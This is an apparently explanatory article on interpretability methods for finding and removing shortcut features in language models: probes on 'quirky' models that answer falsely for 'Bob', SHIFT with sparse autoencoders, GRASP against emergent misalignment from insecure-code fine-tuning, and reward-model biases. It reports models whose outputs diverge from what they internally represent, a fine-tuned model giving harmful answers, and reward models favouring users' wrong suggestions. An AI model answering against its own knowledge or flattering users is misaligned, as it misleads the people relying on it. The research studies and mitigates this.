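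The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen true example a higher score than a false one, so guessing gives 0.5. They then calculated how much of the gap between wrong and right answers the probe recovered:

share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor comes from a probe trained to predict Bob's false answers, and the ceiling from one trained to predict the correct answers on Alice's prompts. The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the gap between the two. When the researchers trained it only on easy questions and tested it on hard ones, it recovered 75% of the gap, with an AUROC of 0.79 compared with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

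Probes on middle layers mostly still gave the correct answer on Bob's prompts, but probes on later layers sometimes switched to Bob's answer. The probes were trained on Alice's prompts, where the correct answer and the model's output are the same, so nothing in the training data distinguishes them. Mallen and colleagues therefore recommend the earliest layer where a probe, judged only on Alice's prompts, does nearly as well as at the best layer.

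As with Waterbirds, the correct answer was still linearly readable from the later layers, but finding it required examples in which the core feature and the misleading cue disagreed. A probe trained on Bob's prompts with correct labels reached an AUROC of 0.862 at the final layer, almost the same as the 0.867 on Alice's prompts.

These models are an easier case than a network that has learned a natural shortcut. They had to give the correct answer whenever the prompt named Alice, so their training rewarded them for keeping it. The fine-tuning method may also matter. Most of the models were fine-tuned with LoRA, which makes only a small, low-rank change to the weights. In a comparison that left out the largest model, training all the weights instead lowered the share recovered by the best probe from 76% to 69%.

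Even an accurate probe may read a direction that has little effect on the model's answer. Mallen and colleagues compared logistic regression with a simpler probe that uses the difference between the average representations of true and false examples. The two recovered almost the same share of the gap, 68% and 69%, but changing the representation along the simpler probe's direction affected the model's output far more. Showing that a model could be made to use a feature therefore requires an experiment that changes the model and measures its answers, because a probe shows only that the feature can be read.

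Disagreement between a probe and a model's output doesn't always indicate hidden knowledge. *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) found that most disagreements occurred when either the probe or the output was uncertain. *MechELK* (2026), which also uses quirky models, counts how often its method reports hidden knowledge where there is none. *Split Personality Training* (2026) tries to close the gap between what can be read from a model and what the model uses. Instead of training an outside probe, it trains an alternate persona inside the model to report the model's knowledge.

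### Deleting shortcut features by hand

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) changed a model's features and measured the effect on its answers. They used Pythia-70M, a small language model, to classify short biographies as those of professors or nurses. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so gender predicted the label perfectly. On balanced data, the classifier's answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and the profession only 61.9%.

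Their method, called SHIFT, uses sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations x at some point in a model as a sum of directions:

x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x)vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Each direction vᵢ has a strength fᵢ(x), and training makes most of the strengths zero for any input. The term b is the same for every input, and ε(x) is the part the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Researchers hope each direction will stand for something a person can recognise, which individual neurons usually do not.

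SHIFT has four steps:

1. Estimate how much the classifier's loss would change if each feature were set to zero, and keep the features with large effects.
2. Have a person inspect the texts that activate each feature and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If necessary, train the classifier further on the original data.

The first step left 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promoted words associated with women.

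| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Agreement with gender | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Best 55 neurons deleted, chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| SHIFT, without further training | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT came within three points of a classifier trained on balanced data, without using any labelled examples of male nurses or female professors. Further training helped even though gender still predicted every label in the training data, presumably because most of the gender features had been deleted. The language model must therefore have represented profession separately enough from gender for information about profession to survive the deletions.

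A projection fitted to the same training data would remove profession along with gender. SHIFT avoids this without group labels, because the autoencoders learn their directions from general text and a person chooses among them by meaning instead of by correlation.

The experiment covered only one small model, one pair of professions and one shortcut. Marks and colleagues say SHIFT works without advance knowledge of the shortcut, but they had built the dataset around gender themselves. The autoencoders also failed to reconstruct between 1% and 15% of the variance in the activations, and inspection would miss a shortcut in that remainder.

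### Later tests of sparse autoencoders

Other researchers have since turned SHIFT into an automatic benchmark for sparse autoencoders. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) defines the score as

(A_after − A_before) / (A_balanced − A_before)

where A_before and A_after are the classifier's accuracies before and after deletion, and A_balanced is the accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data. By this formula, the original SHIFT experiment would score 0.86 before further training. *SAEBench* (2025) includes the same test, but selects features using a probe trained to predict the shortcut. It therefore measures how cleanly an autoencoder separates a known shortcut, and not whether a person could find an unknown one.

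Better autoencoders improve the results. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports that autoencoders specialised for rare concepts improve worst-group accuracy on the biographies by 12.5% over ordinary ones. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that a new training method gives consistently higher benchmark scores on a 160-million-parameter version of Pythia.

All of these studies compare autoencoders mainly with each other. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared autoencoders with ordinary probes on 113 classification tasks, using activations from Gemma-2-9B, a much larger model. Adding autoencoder probes to a set of standard methods slightly lowered accuracy on average. The autoencoders gave no consistent advantage with scarce data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels, and often did worse when the test data differed from the training data.

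Kantamneni and colleagues also tried a version of SHIFT's central step, using another language model to rank features by relevance and discard the ones that looked spurious. This raised AUROC on changed data by only 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another. Most of the drop in performance came from features that were relevant to the task but narrower than their descriptions. For example, one feature recognised mentions of a living room with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French.

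Autoencoders can still help people notice a shortcut. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, an autoencoder feature that responded mainly to punctuation separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82. The researchers then found that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, while the human texts more often ended in a space. But a logistic regression also responded most strongly to punctuation when they applied it to other text, so they didn't need the autoencoder to find the shortcut.

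These results do not contradict SHIFT, because the biographies included no labelled examples that ordinary probes could use to separate gender from profession. They suggest that when such examples exist, a plain linear classifier uses them at least as well.

### Keeping a feature but preventing new reliance on it

Deleting a feature can do harm if the model also uses it legitimately. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) leave the feature in place and stop fine-tuning from increasing the model's reliance on it. One of their examples is a model fine-tuned to write insecure code, which also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. They argue that the training examples share a malicious persona as well as a coding task, and that the model learns both. In an earlier experiment by Betley and others,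 fine-tuning on the same insecure code did not lead to such harmful answers when the code was presented as teaching material.

Their method, GRASP, first fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way and finds the strongest direction of change in each adapted weight matrix. This direction consists of an input direction v and an output direction u. The researchers then discard the fine-tuned weights and start again, removing that direction from every gradient g:

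g → g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩uvᵀ

In the two-entry classifier, this would mean holding the weight on s at its pretrained value and training only the weight on c. In a 32-billion-parameter coding model, GRASP removed all the measured misalignment and kept 98% of the fine-tuned model's performance on the task. In a smaller model trained on bad medical advice, it reduced misalignment to about a fifth.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that the strongest direction is close to the shortcut when the shortcut is consistent across examples, poorly predicted by the pretrained model and simpler than the task. If these assumptions fail, the strongest direction could belong to the task itself, and GRASP would block useful learning. The researchers recommend inspecting the direction before removing it.

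The comparison with Waterbirds is also loose. In Waterbirds, the background helps a network choose between two labels, whereas the persona is present in every training example and spreads to other topics. The experiment shows that one can limit a model's reliance on a direction during fine-tuning, but does not test whether a neglected core feature is still readable.

### Shortcuts in reward models

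A reward model is a language model trained to score answers by how much people would prefer them, and developers use its scores to train other models. Its last layer turns the final representation into a single number, so reward models resemble image classifiers more than ordinary language models do. Answer length is a well-known shortcut, because a longer answer can get a higher score without being better.

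Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, looked for such shortcuts in five reward models. To find the direction for length, they subtracted the average representation of short correct answers from that of long correct answers to the same maths problems. They scaled the difference to a unit vector p, then removed that direction from each representation h just before the last layer.

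With a linear last layer, this has the same effect as changing the layer's weights w:

w · (h − (p · h)p) = (w − (w · p)p) · h

The right-hand side is a new last layer that ignores p. Fein and colleagues showed that a last layer that ignores length can still recognise good answers, although they did not refit the layer on balanced data. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of whether reward models prefer the better answer, fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

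In the oldest of the five models, which favoured long answers, removing the direction cut the correlation between length and reward from 0.61 to 0.07. Several newer models penalised long answers, probably because their developers had overcorrected. The researchers also had the reward models choose among 64 answers to each new maths problem. Removing the direction cut the average correlation between length and reward, ignoring its sign, from 0.076 to 0.007, and slightly raised the share of correct choices, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

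Stated confidence was harder to remove safely, because it can be both a shortcut and a useful signal. Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between the level of confidence each reward model preferred and whether the model could identify the correct answer. Removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. Removing them at half strength left the second model's correlation unchanged.

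The method failed for agreement with the user. The researchers selected questions that each reward model could answer correctly, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models preferred the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing a direction for agreement could not reduce these errors without side effects, such as making the models less likely to agree when the user was right.

Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement and useful signals share a direction in these models. But there are other ways to choose a direction than taking the difference between two averages, and other ways to change the last layer than removing that direction. A stronger test would refit the layer on examples in which the user is right half the time, so that agreement no longer predicts the correct answer. If the refitted layer still followed the user's wrong suggestions, the problem would more likely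 be in the features.
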